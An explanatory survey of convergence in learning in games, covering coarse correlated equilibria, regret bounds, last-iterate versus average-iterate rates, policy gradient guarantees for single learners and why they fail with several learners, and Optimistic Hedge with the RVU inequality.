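# How fast independent learners converge in games, and why single-agent bounds do not carry over

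## What does it mean for independent learners to converge?

Learning in games, a field on the border of game theory and machine learning, studies what happens when several decision-makers adjust their behaviour from experience at the same time, so that each is part of the environment the others are learning about. Examples include two neighbouring petrol stations that reset their prices every morning after looking at yesterday's takings, and two copies of a game-playing program that trains against itself. The learners are independent when each updates from its own payoffs and feedback, without knowing the others' payoff functions or communicating with them.

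Researchers want to know whether independent learners settle, where they settle, and how many rounds that takes. But "converge" has several meanings here, and a rate that holds under one of them can be false under another.

### A stage game and its equilibria

A stage game consists of some players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The tutorial *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing from different streets and each can stop or go. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

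| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 goes | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one's own actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes and the other stops. In the third, each driver stops with probability 5/6. Against that driver, going earns 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0, the same as stopping, so neither driver has a reason to change. This equilibrium is still poor, because each driver expects a payoff of 0 and they crash one time in 36.

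The drivers do better with a traffic light that shows "go" to one and "stop" to the other, choosing who goes with equal probability. Each driver's expected payoff is then 1/2, and neither gains by disobeying. This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions such that no player, having seen its own recommendation, gains by doing something else. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition. It requires only that no player gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing its recommendation, rather than following whatever recommendation it gets. A driver who commits to "go" expects 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 5 = −2, and one who commits to "stop" gets 0. Both are less than 1/2, so the traffic light is also a CCE.

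With only two actions per player the two notions coincide, because "always go" departs from obedience only when the light shows "stop". They differ in larger games. Anagnostides and colleagues give a four-action example in which both players earn 2 if they both play action 1 or both play action 2, and the distribution puts half its weight on each of these outcomes. The row player also has an action 3, which earns 3 against the opponent's action 1 and nothing otherwise, and an action 4, which earns 3 against action 2 and nothing otherwise. Committing to action 3 or 4 in advance earns 1.5 on average, less than 2, so the distribution is a CCE. But a row player who is told "1" knows the opponent will play action 1, and earns 3 by switching to action 3. A CCE can even put all its weight on strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

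Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, so the CCE is the weakest of the three. Researchers still use it, partly because finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable in general, and partly because simple learning rules lead to a CCE.

### Regret, and what small regret buys

Let the players meet for T rounds. For one of them, write uₜ(a) for the expected payoff that action a would have earned in round t against the strategies the others used in that round, and vₜ for the expected payoff of the strategy the player actually used. The player's regret is

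Reg(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ vₜ,

the shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this quantity grows more slowly than T. Standard algorithms keep it to order √T however the others behave, as Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, explains, and there are faster bounds for the case in which all the players use suitable rules.

Suppose every player's regret after T rounds is at most R. Let μ be the distribution over joint actions produced by a mediator who picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and draws each player's action from the strategy that player used in that round. A player who follows μ has expected payoff (1/T) Σₜ vₜ, and a player who commits to action a while the others follow μ has expected payoff (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(a). For the best a, the second payoff exceeds the first by Reg(T)/T, which is at most R/T. No player can therefore gain more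 than R/T by committing to a fixed action, so μ is by definition an (R/T)-approximate CCE.

This completes the proof, which places no condition on the payoffs or the number of players. Although players randomise independently in every round, μ can be correlated because it mixes T different independent distributions. The round number is the shared signal, as the traffic light was. R must bound every player's regret, not just the average. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2023) points out that some players can have negative regret, so the average across players can be small even when one player's regret is large.

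A stricter measure, swap regret, compares what the player earned with what it would have earned if, for each action separately, it had replaced every use of that action with another. The same argument then yields an approximate correlated equilibrium.

### Two meanings of "repeated"

The learners play a game many times, but this is not what game theorists usually call a repeated game. The two uses of "repeated" are easy to confuse.

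In the learning literature, players repeatedly play the same one-shot game, each adjusting a mixed strategy for it, and researchers judge the result by the equilibria of the one-shot game. The theory of repeated games instead treats the whole sequence of rounds as the game. A strategy is then a rule that assigns a distribution over actions to every possible history of play, as Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) define it in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action, is a very simple example. Most strategies are far more complex. Two players with two actions each can generate more than a million different ten-round histories, and a strategy has to specify what to do after each of them.

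A learning algorithm reacts to past play, so it is formally a repeated-game strategy. But regret is computed by changing the player's own actions while holding everyone else's play fixed, whereas a deviation in a repeated game changes what the others do later.

Players can satisfy a regret bound and still end up with an outcome that is worse for both, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Each of two players cooperates or defects, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. In Liu and colleagues' version, mutual defection gives each player 0.2 a round, against 0.6 for mutual cooperation. Constant defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the stage game, so players with vanishing regret end up there. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and form a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Yet their regret grows linearly, because it is calculated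 against the opponent's recorded moves, and defecting against constant cooperation would have given a higher payoff in every round. If a player had actually defected from the start, the opponent would have started defecting in round two.

### What an independent learner gets to see

Many papers call independent learning "uncoupled", but they do not all define the term the same way. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, use a strict version, "radically uncoupled", in which players cannot observe one another's policies, losses or random bits, and have no shared source of randomness. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, forbid communication and seeing the opponent's action. They acknowledge that their definition is a bit informal, since a player could in principle pass information by choosing odd strategies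 that show up in the other's losses. One of their algorithms begins with a random number shared by both players, so that both explore in the same rounds, which Yorulmaz and colleagues' definition would not allow. Two rates for "uncoupled" learners may therefore rest on different assumptions about what the learners share.

The other thing to check is what feedback the players get. Suppose that in chicken Player 2 stops with probability 1/2, and Player 1 goes. Under full-information feedback, which many authors call gradient feedback, Player 1 then sees the expected payoff of both actions: 0 for stopping and −2 for going. Under noisy feedback it sees the same two numbers with random errors that average to zero. Under bandit feedback it sees only the realised payoff of the action it took, here either 1 or −5, and learns nothing about stopping. To learn an action's payoff, a bandit learner has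 to take that action, and it may play badly in the meantime. Some models fall in between. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), each player sees its own payoff and also the opponent's action, which Fiegel and colleagues' definition rules out.

### Which strategies have to converge

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and there is a standard measure of distance from equilibrium. The duality gap adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the opponent stays put. If the row player uses x, the column player uses y, and A is the matrix of the row player's payoffs, then

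gap(x, y) = max over x′ of x′ᵀAy − min over y′ of xᵀAy′.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. Suppose the row player uses (0.6, 0.4), meaning heads with probability 0.6, and the column player uses (0.5, 0.5). Both of the row player's actions earn 0 against (0.5, 0.5), so the first term is 0. The column player's best reply to (0.6, 0.4) is tails, which leaves the row player with 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. The gap is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. All of it comes from the column player, who could gain 0.2 a round by always showing tails.

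Farina proves that in a zero-sum game the gap of the players' time-averaged strategies equals the sum of their two regrets divided by T. The two players' payoffs cancel in every round, so the sum of the regrets contains only the total payoffs of each player's best fixed strategy. Divided by T, these are the two terms of the gap. The time-averaged strategies of no-regret learners therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

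The players' average strategies can reach equilibrium even when the strategies they actually play do not. Suppose the players of matching pennies repeat the cycle heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails, tails–heads, as happens when they take turns switching to a best reply. After each full cycle, both averages are exactly (0.5, 0.5), and both regrets and the gap of the averages are zero. But in every individual round the gap is 2, its maximum. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that large classes of standard no-regret algorithms can also cycle in zero-sum games, or even behave chaotically.

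Convergence can therefore mean different things. An average-iterate rate bounds the gap of the time-averaged strategies. A last-iterate rate bounds the gap of the strategies in use at round T. A best-iterate rate bounds the smallest gap in any round up to T, so it is weaker than a last-iterate rate. It is also of limited use to an independent learner, who cannot compute the gap and so cannot tell which round had the smallest one. The cycle above converges only in the average iterate.

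Last-iterate convergence matters when learners are playing in earnest, because their payoffs come from the strategies they use, not from the average of those strategies. It also matters in practice because nobody knows a clean way to average strategies that neural networks represent. A last-iterate guarantee should hold at every T, not just at a horizon fixed in advance. Cai and colleagues explain that with a known horizon, a learner could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds, play its average strategy in the last round, and claim last-iterate convergence.

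### How to read a rate

An error of order T^(−a) falls to ε after about ε^(−1/a) rounds, if one ignores constants.

| Rate | Rounds to reach accuracy 0.01 | Extra rounds to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T | 100 | 2 times as many |
| 1/√T | 10,000 | 4 times as many |
| T^(−1/4) | 100 million | 16 times as many |

The bottom two rows can have different convergence rates even when the game and the feedback are the same, because they require different strategies to converge. For independent learners with bandit feedback in zero-sum matrix games, Fiegel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a last-iterate rate better than T^(−1/4), while the average iterate can reach 1/√T.

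Ignoring constants can hide a lot, though, including logarithmic factors. Daskalakis and colleagues bound regret by a multiple of log⁴T, which people commonly summarise as convergence to a CCE at a rate of about 1/T. With base-2 logarithms and every other factor dropped, log⁴T/T falls below 0.01 at around 40 million rounds, whereas 1/T reaches 0.01 at 100 rounds.

Constants that depend on the game can make a convergence rate misleading. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, distinguish uniform rates, which use one constant for all games of a given size and payoff range, from rates whose constant may be arbitrarily bad in particular games. Optimistic multiplicative weights, a popular learning rule, has no uniform last-iterate rate. After T rounds, it does have a game-dependent last-iterate bound that shrinks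 exponentially in T/C, but C is at least of order e^(1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. If δ is 1%, e^(1/δ) is about 3 × 10^43.

The gap also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Most theorems assume payoffs between 0 and 1, but those in the matching pennies game above span a range of 2, so its gap of 0.2 corresponds to 0.1 on the usual scale.

The constant in a lower bound also matters. The T^(−1/4) lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues has a constant of 1/236, so it rules out an accuracy of 0.001 only for about the first 320 rounds. With a constant of 1, it would rule out that accuracy for the first trillion rounds.

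## Why do single-agent convergence bounds fail with several learners?

An independent learner adjusts its own strategy and treats the other players as part of its environment. Its task therefore resembles ordinary optimisation, in which small changes of strategy raise or lower a payoff. Optimisation theory has precise convergence bounds for a single learner, but they fail when applied to each player in turn, for reasons found in their proofs.

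### One learner on a fixed function

Gradient descent minimises a function f by repeatedly taking a small step downhill, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η f′(xₜ), where η is the step size. Suppose that f is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and that its slope changes gradually. Then for small η each step lowers f by at least (η/2) f′(xₜ)². Convexity adds that f(xₜ) − f(x\*) is at most f′(xₜ)(xₜ − x\*), where x\* is the minimiser. Expanding (xₜ₊₁ − x\*)² and substituting both inequalities gives

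(xₜ₊₁ − x\*)² ≤ (xₜ − x\*)² − 2η [f(xₜ₊₁) − f(x\*)].

Every step with a large remaining error greatly reduces the squared distance to x\*, which cannot fall below zero. The errors over T steps therefore total at most (x₀ − x\*)²/(2η). Because f falls at every step, the last error is the smallest, so it is at most (x₀ − x\*)²/(2ηT).

This is a last-iterate rate of 1/T. Convergence is faster for functions that curve at least as sharply as some parabola, because their error shrinks by a constant factor per step, which optimisers call linear convergence. With f(x) = x²/2 and η = 0.1, the update is xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ, and after 100 steps only 0.003% of the initial distance to the minimum remains.

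### Policy gradient and gradient domination

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one learner in an environment that changes with its actions. It has S states and A actions. At each step the learner sees the state, picks an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its value V is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one now. The discount factor γ is below 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), called the "effective horizon", which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

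Policy gradient methods compute how V changes with each action probability, then change the probabilities in the direction that increases V. V is not concave, so the argument for convex functions does not carry over directly. For example, if a reward requires the right action in two successive states, and the policy picks those actions with probabilities p and q, the value is proportional to pq, which is not concave.

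Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced convexity with a weaker property, gradient domination. Let ρ be the distribution of starting states that matters in the end, and μ the one the learner trains on. Write G(π) for the largest first-order gain available from π, meaning the most that V would rise under any change of policy if the gradient at π stayed the same. Then

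V\*(ρ) − V(ρ) ≤ D/(1−γ) × G(π), with D = maxₛ d\*(s)/μ(s),

where V\* is the optimal value and d\*(s) is the discounted share of time that an optimal policy, started from ρ, spends in state s. A policy with a small gradient is therefore nearly optimal, and the learner cannot stall at a bad policy, provided that D is not too large.

The distribution mismatch coefficient D enters the proof because the shortfall V\* − V and the gradient weight states differently. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The shortfall equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions over the states that the optimal policy visits. The gradient contains the same advantages, but weighted by the states that the current policy visits. D bounds how much the guarantee weakens when the proof replaces one weighting with the other.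 If the optimal policy spends 30% of its time in a state where training starts 1% of the time, D is at least 30. If training never starts there, D is infinite.

Agarwal and colleagues showed with a chain of H + 2 states that some such term is unavoidable. The learner starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and one of its four actions moves it forward. If H = 600 and a policy tries every action but moves forward with probability below 1/4 in every state, its gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, although its value is at least 75 below the optimum. This result applies to methods that follow gradients, but other algorithms that explore deliberately solve the chain in a reasonable number of steps.

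### The single-agent rates

The simplest method, projected gradient ascent, adds a multiple of the gradient to the action probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. Each small step raises V by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. V cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), so the gradient cannot stay large for long, and by gradient domination a small gradient implies a small error. The guarantee covers the best policy found in T steps. This is hardly a drawback for a single learner, which can estimate the value of each policy it tries and keep the best. An independent learner in a game cannot estimate the duality gap in the same way to choose among the policies it has tried.

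Most practical systems use a softmax policy instead, which gives each action a score θ and plays it with probability proportional to exp(θ). Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on these scores eventually reaches the optimum, but they gave no rate and conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved a rate of 1/t. The constant in this rate contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the optimal action has in any state at any point during learning.

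That constant can be very large even with a single state. Mei and colleagues gave three actions the rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the learner was close to optimal after 100 iterations. Starting from (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), it took more than 7,000 to escape from the second-best action. The gradient for an action's score is its probability times its advantage. At the bad start, this is 0.01 × 0.851 for the best action and 0.05 × 0.751 for the second-best, so the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast. Once the second-best action dominates, the best action's advantage is only about 0.1, which slows the escape.

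With many states, such delays compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built an MDP with at most three actions per state on which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

iterations to bring the average error down to 0.07, for constants c₁ and c₂. The learner has exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and uniform starting states, so D is at most S. The key states form a chain in which the best action pays off only after the learner has mastered earlier states. Until then the action looks bad, and gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability. When it finally becomes the best choice, its probability is so small that its gradient is too. Each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time of the state two places earlier. If one state takes 1,000 iterations, and constants are ignored, the next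 ones in line take about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. But the theorem requires γ above 0.96 and at least a constant times (1−γ)⁻⁶ states, which is already 244 million times that constant at γ = 0.96, and Li and colleagues do not give the constants. It rules out a general polynomial guarantee, but it does not show how often ordinary problems behave this way.

Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that how often the learner visits a state no longer matters. It runs the multiplicative weights rule from game theory separately in each state, multiplying each action's probability by exp(η × advantage/(1−γ)) and renormalising. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a large enough step size, it reaches an error of ε in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations, regardless of the number of states and actions.

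The last column below gives the value of each bound for 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9, uniform starting states (so D is at most 10) and a target error of 0.1. M is the largest value of 1/μ(s), here 10.

| Method, with exact gradients | Iterations that suffice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent (2019) | 64γSAD²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) | 12 trillion |
| Softmax policy gradient (2020) | 16SD²M/(c²(1−γ)⁶ε) | 1.6 trillion/c² |
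| Natural policy gradient (2019) | 2/((1−γ)²ε) | 2,000 |

These are upper bounds, and Li and colleagues warn against ranking algorithms by them, since a fast algorithm may have a loose bound. Their lower bound does establish that softmax policy gradient can be much slower than natural policy gradient.

Researchers have since tightened several of the upper bounds. *On the Convergence of Projected Policy Gradient for Any Constant Step Sizes* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) removed the requirement of a tiny step size and showed that the projected method reaches an exact optimum in finitely many iterations. The bound on its error after k iterations is now proportional to 1/k instead of 1/√k, and *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) showed that the method converges linearly before it terminates. For policy mirror descent, a family that includes natural policy gradient, *On the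 Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) proved linear convergence with growing step sizes, at a rate that depends on the mismatch coefficient. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (2023) removed that dependence by adapting the step sizes to the current policy, so that the error shrinks by a factor of γ per iteration.

Work from 2026 extends such results to other kinds of MDP, still for a single learner. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers problems that end after H steps, where the error from step h onwards is of order (H−h+1)²/t after t iterations. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) gives a linear rate for a learner that maximises its long-run average reward.

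### Four assumptions

The proofs rest on four assumptions, each of which can fail when other learners are present.

1. A fixed objective. The learner climbs the same function at every step. The sums in the proofs simplify only because the value at the end of one step is also the value at the start of the next. In a game, a player's value depends on the others' policies. While they hold still the player faces an ordinary MDP, and gradient domination applies to it. After they move, it faces a different MDP.

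2. A quantity that improves at every step. Gradient descent lowers f each time, and natural policy gradient never lowers the value of any state. This is what turns a bound on the average error into a bound on the last one, and what stops the gradient from staying large. A player's update in a game improves its payoff against the strategies the others have just used, and their simultaneous updates can cancel the gain.

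3. A single optimal value. An MDP may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, and one policy is optimal from every starting state. The analysis of natural policy gradient follows the distance to that one policy from start to finish. Two-player zero-sum games also have a single equilibrium value. General games need not: in chicken, a driver earns 1 in one Nash equilibrium and 0 in the other two.

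4. Coverage. Training has to reach the states that matter, which a finite D ensures. Natural policy gradient seems to escape this, but only because it receives exact advantages for every state. When the learner has to approximate them, the mismatch coefficient comes back into the bound of Agarwal and colleagues.

With several learners, coverage also depends on what the others do. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) uses a "minimax" mismatch coefficient for two-player zero-sum games. It compares the starting distribution with the states a player visits when it best-responds to an opponent, and takes the worst case over the opponent's policies, so it is generally larger than D.

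A game can have a single value and no coverage problem and still defeat gradient learners.

### Two learners with a step size of 0.1

Let one player choose x to minimise xy while the other chooses y to maximise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. There are no states to cover, and each player's own problem is as simple as it could be, because the payoff is linear in its own variable. With a step size of 0.1, the players update to

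xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1yₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 0.1xₜ.

When we square the updated x and y and add them, the cross terms cancel, and x² + y² grows by a factor of exactly 1.01. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 1.64 times its starting value. The single learner on x²/2, with the same step size and number of steps, had almost reached its minimum.

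At x = y = 1 the payoff xy is 1. The minimiser's step alone would lower it to 0.9, and the maximiser's step alone would raise it to 1.1. When both move, it becomes 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so neither player gains the 0.1 it would have gained by moving alone. No quantity improves at every step, so nothing forces the gradients to become small.

A smaller step size does not solve the problem. With steps of 0.01 and ten times as many of them, the distance to the equilibrium still grows by 5%, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the players circle the equilibrium forever. Extragradient and optimistic updates, which use a prediction of the opponent's movement, do converge here. The second assumption can hold again in other games that have a potential function, a single function that rises whenever any player improves its own payoff.

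### When cycling still gives equilibrium payoffs

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analyzed gradient ascent in every game with two players and two actions each. Let α and β be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first action. Each player's gradient depends only on the other's strategy. If r₁₁, r₁₂, r₂₁ and r₂₂ are the row player's payoffs, the row player's gradient is uβ minus a constant, where u = r₁₁ + r₂₂ − r₁₂ − r₂₁. Similarly, the column player's gradient is u′α minus a constant, where u′ is the same combination of the column player's payoffs.

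If u and u′ have opposite signs, as in matching pennies, where they are 4 and −4, the strategies move along ellipses. When the centre of the ellipses lies inside the square of valid strategies, it is a Nash equilibrium, and the strategies circle it without reaching it. Otherwise they settle at an equilibrium on the boundary. In chicken, both numbers are −6, and the strategies move away from the mixed equilibrium, in which each driver stops with probability 5/6, from almost every starting point. One driver ends up always stopping and the other always going. The starting strategies determine which driver does which, since the one initially more likely to stop ends up always stopping and earns 0, while the other earns 1.

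Singh and colleagues proved that the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even when their strategies never settle. When the strategies move along an ellipse, α varies around its central value as a cosine and β as a sine. Over a full cycle, the two deviations average zero, and so does their product. Expected payoffs are linear in α, β and αβ, so the average payoff equals the payoff at the centre.

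The theorem applies to infinitely small steps. Singh and colleagues also state it for step sizes that decrease over time, but they only sketch the proof and give no convergence rate. Their players also see each other's mixed strategies, so they have full information.

### Several controllers of one linear system

In the xy game, the players drift away from the equilibrium only because their steps have a finite size. In some other games, the equilibrium itself repels them, and averaging does not help.

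The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control engineering. A controller steers a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the control input, and tries to minimize a cost that is quadratic in both. Policy gradient converges to the optimal controller here, although the problem is not convex. In a linear-quadratic game, several controllers act on the same system, each with its own costs. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that a point where every player's gradient is zero is always a Nash equilibrium, provided that the starting states vary in every direction. This is the counterpart of gradient domination, so that half of the single-agent argument still holds with several learners. The other half, that following gradients leads to a point where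 they are zero, fails.

Mazumdar and colleagues showed that some of these games have an equilibrium that is a saddle point of the joint dynamics, attracting in some directions and repelling in others. Players who start at random near such an equilibrium have probability zero of converging to it, however small their steps. In one game they simulated, the relevant eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. With their step size of 0.05, each step multiplies a small deviation in each of these directions by 1 − 0.05 × the eigenvalue, or about 0.46, 0.90, 1.01 and 1.003. The deviation shrinks in the first two directions and grows in the other two.

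To see how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 random games for each of many parameter settings, with two players, a two-dimensional state and one input per player. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that was a saddle point. They tested only one equilibrium per game, so players might still reach a different one in games that have several. The family of games is also small, but these are about the simplest games with continuous states and actions. In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, an equilibrium cannot be a saddle of this kind, and local convergence always holds.

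In the two games simulated in full, the players started close to the equilibrium, moved away and settled into a cycle. The time average of their strategies was not an equilibrium, and their average payoffs did not necessarily match equilibrium payoffs. The averaging argument of Singh and colleagues requires payoffs to be linear in each player's strategy, and the costs here are not. Similarly, Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich point out that the usual proofs that average strategies converge rely on convexity, which zero-sum games with states lack.

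## How fast do learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium?

In a stage game with finitely many actions, payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so averaging over rounds works again. If no player's regret exceeds R after T rounds, the average joint play is an (R/T)-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). The speed of convergence therefore depends on how small independent learners can keep the largest regret among them. Until 2015, the best regret bound for general games grew like √T. Learning rules known since August 2026 keep every player's regret below a fixed constant, however long they play.

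Below, each of n players has d actions and full-information feedback. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless an example gives others, and logarithms are natural.

### Hedge and the √T barrier

Hedge, another name for the multiplicative weights rule, keeps a running total U(a) of what each action would have earned so far. It plays action a with probability proportional to exp(ηU(a)), where η is the step size. To bound its regret, follow the quantity

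Φ = (1/η) log Σₐ exp(ηU(a)),

a smoothed version of the largest total. Φ starts at (log d)/η and is never below the largest U(a). In a round in which Hedge earns vₜ, Φ rises by at most vₜ + η/8, by a standard inequality for payoffs between 0 and 1. After T rounds the best action's total is therefore at most (log d)/η + Σₜ vₜ + ηT/8, which means that

Reg(T) ≤ (log d)/η + ηT/8.

A small step size makes the first term large because the learner is slow to leave its uniform starting strategy, while a large step size makes the second term large because the learner overreacts to each round. Setting η = √(8 log d/T) minimizes the sum of the two terms and gives a regret of at most √(T log d/2), whatever the other players do. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round.

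No learning rule can guarantee regret of lower order than √T against an adversary, an opponent who picks every payoff vector knowing the learner's algorithm. If a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions has a payoff of 1 and which has 0, any learner's expected total is T/2. But the action that happens to do better over the T rounds has a total that exceeds T/2 by about 0.4√T on average. After 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected regret is therefore about 40, while Hedge guarantees at most 59 with two actions.

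Other learners are much easier to predict than a coin. An action's expected payoff changes only when the opponents change their strategies, and opponents running Hedge do this slowly. In one round, each of their probabilities grows or shrinks by a factor of at most e^η, or about 1% when η = 0.01. Against a single opponent, the expected payoff of any action then moves by at most about 0.005 per round, while the adversary in the coin example could move it by 1.

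### Optimistic Hedge

Optimistic Hedge exploits this by counting the latest payoff vector twice, the second time as a forecast of the next one. With uₜ(a) for the payoff of action a in round t, the update is

xₜ₊₁(a) ∝ xₜ(a) exp(η[2uₜ(a) − uₜ₋₁(a)]).

The term −uₜ₋₁(a) removes the old forecast once the true payoff is known. If an action's payoff was 0.5 and then 0.6, Hedge would put 0.6 in the exponent. Optimistic Hedge puts 0.7, as if the payoff were about to rise by another 0.1. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1980 method by Popov for finding saddle points, which Rakhlin and Sridharan brought into online learning in 2013.

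### The RVU inequality

Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues worked out how much a good forecast helps a learner in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (2015). Let hₜ be the strategy that plain Hedge would play in round t, given the payoffs of the first t − 1 rounds. Optimistic Hedge plays xₜ, which is in effect a guess at hₜ₊₁, the strategy Hedge would play if it also knew the payoffs of round t. The guess is exact if the payoffs in round t are the same as in round t − 1 (uₜ = uₜ₋₁).

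Write D(p‖q) for the relative entropy, which measures how far two distributions differ and is zero only if they coincide. Hedge's strategy maximises the expected total payoff plus 1/η times the strategy's entropy, and Φ is the value of that maximum. Any other strategy p falls short of the maximum by exactly 1/η times its relative entropy to Hedge's strategy. Applying this fact once to xₜ and once to hₜ₊₁ shows that Φ rises in round t by exactly

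uₜ·xₜ + (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)·(hₜ₊₁ − xₜ) − (1/η)[D(hₜ₊₁‖xₜ) + D(xₜ‖hₜ)].

The first term is the payoff the learner earns, the second is a penalty for a wrong forecast, and the third is a credit for moving.

Let eₜ be the largest change in any action's payoff from round t − 1 to round t, and let sₜ = Σₐ |xₜ(a) − xₜ₋₁(a)| measure how far the learner moved. The forecast cost is at most eₜ times the distance between hₜ₊₁ and xₜ, and relative entropy is at least half the square of that distance. Half of the corresponding credit therefore covers the forecast cost except for ηeₜ². The triangle inequality turns the remaining credits into a multiple of sₜ². Adding up the rounds as before gives

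Reg(T) ≤ (log d)/η + η Σₜ eₜ² − (1/(8η)) Σₜ sₜ².

This is the RVU inequality, short for "regret bounded by variation in utilities", where utilities are payoffs. It holds for any sequence of payoffs. If the payoffs hardly change, the regret is little more than (log d)/η.

### One player's regret and the sum of regrets

Now let all n players use the rule. A player's payoffs change only when the others move, so its eₜ is at most the sum of the others' sₜ. Squaring this and adding over players shows that the sum of the eₜ² terms is at most (n−1)² times the sum of the sₜ² terms. With η = 1/(4(n−1)), the amount subtracted for movement is then twice the amount added for forecast error, and the sum of all regrets never exceeds 4n(n−1) log d + 1/2. For three players with 10 actions each, this bound is about 56, regardless of the number of rounds.

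In two-player zero-sum games, this is enough for the average strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, because the sum of the regrets equals T times the duality gap of those averages. The sum also cannot be negative, so the players' total movement is limited. If they moved more, the leftover negative terms in the regret bound would push the sum below zero. Limited movement makes payoffs predictable, which keeps each player's own regret to at most 12 log d + 1.

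This argument fails in games where regret can be very negative. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers can take turns, one going in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Their average play matches the traffic light. Each driver averages 1/2 a round, while the best fixed action would average 0, so each has regret −T/2. The distance from a CCE depends only on the largest regret, and when other regrets can be this negative, a bound on the sum does very little to limit it. A sum of 50 is possible even if one player has regret 2,050, as long as two others have −1,000 each.

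For a single player, the RVU inequality directly gives a weaker bound. Strategies move by order η per round, so payoffs change by at most order nη, and the regret is at most (log d)/η plus a multiple of n²η³T. Balancing the two terms with η = 1/(√n · T^(1/4)) gives a regret of order √n · log d · T^(1/4), which was the 2015 result. Later bounds have removed the dependence on T.

### Eleven years of regret bounds

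The table takes its bounds from Ha and Luo (2026), *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, and adds the two-player result of Dagan and colleagues. All the bounds assume that every player uses the same rule, and the table omits constant factors.

| Date | Learning rule | Each player's regret after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Optimistic Hedge | √n log d T^(1/4) |
| 2020 | Optimistic Hedge, two players | (log d)^(5/6) T^(1/6) |
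| 2021 | Optimistic Hedge | n log d log⁴T |
| 2022 | Optimistic updates on an enlarged strategy space | nd log T |
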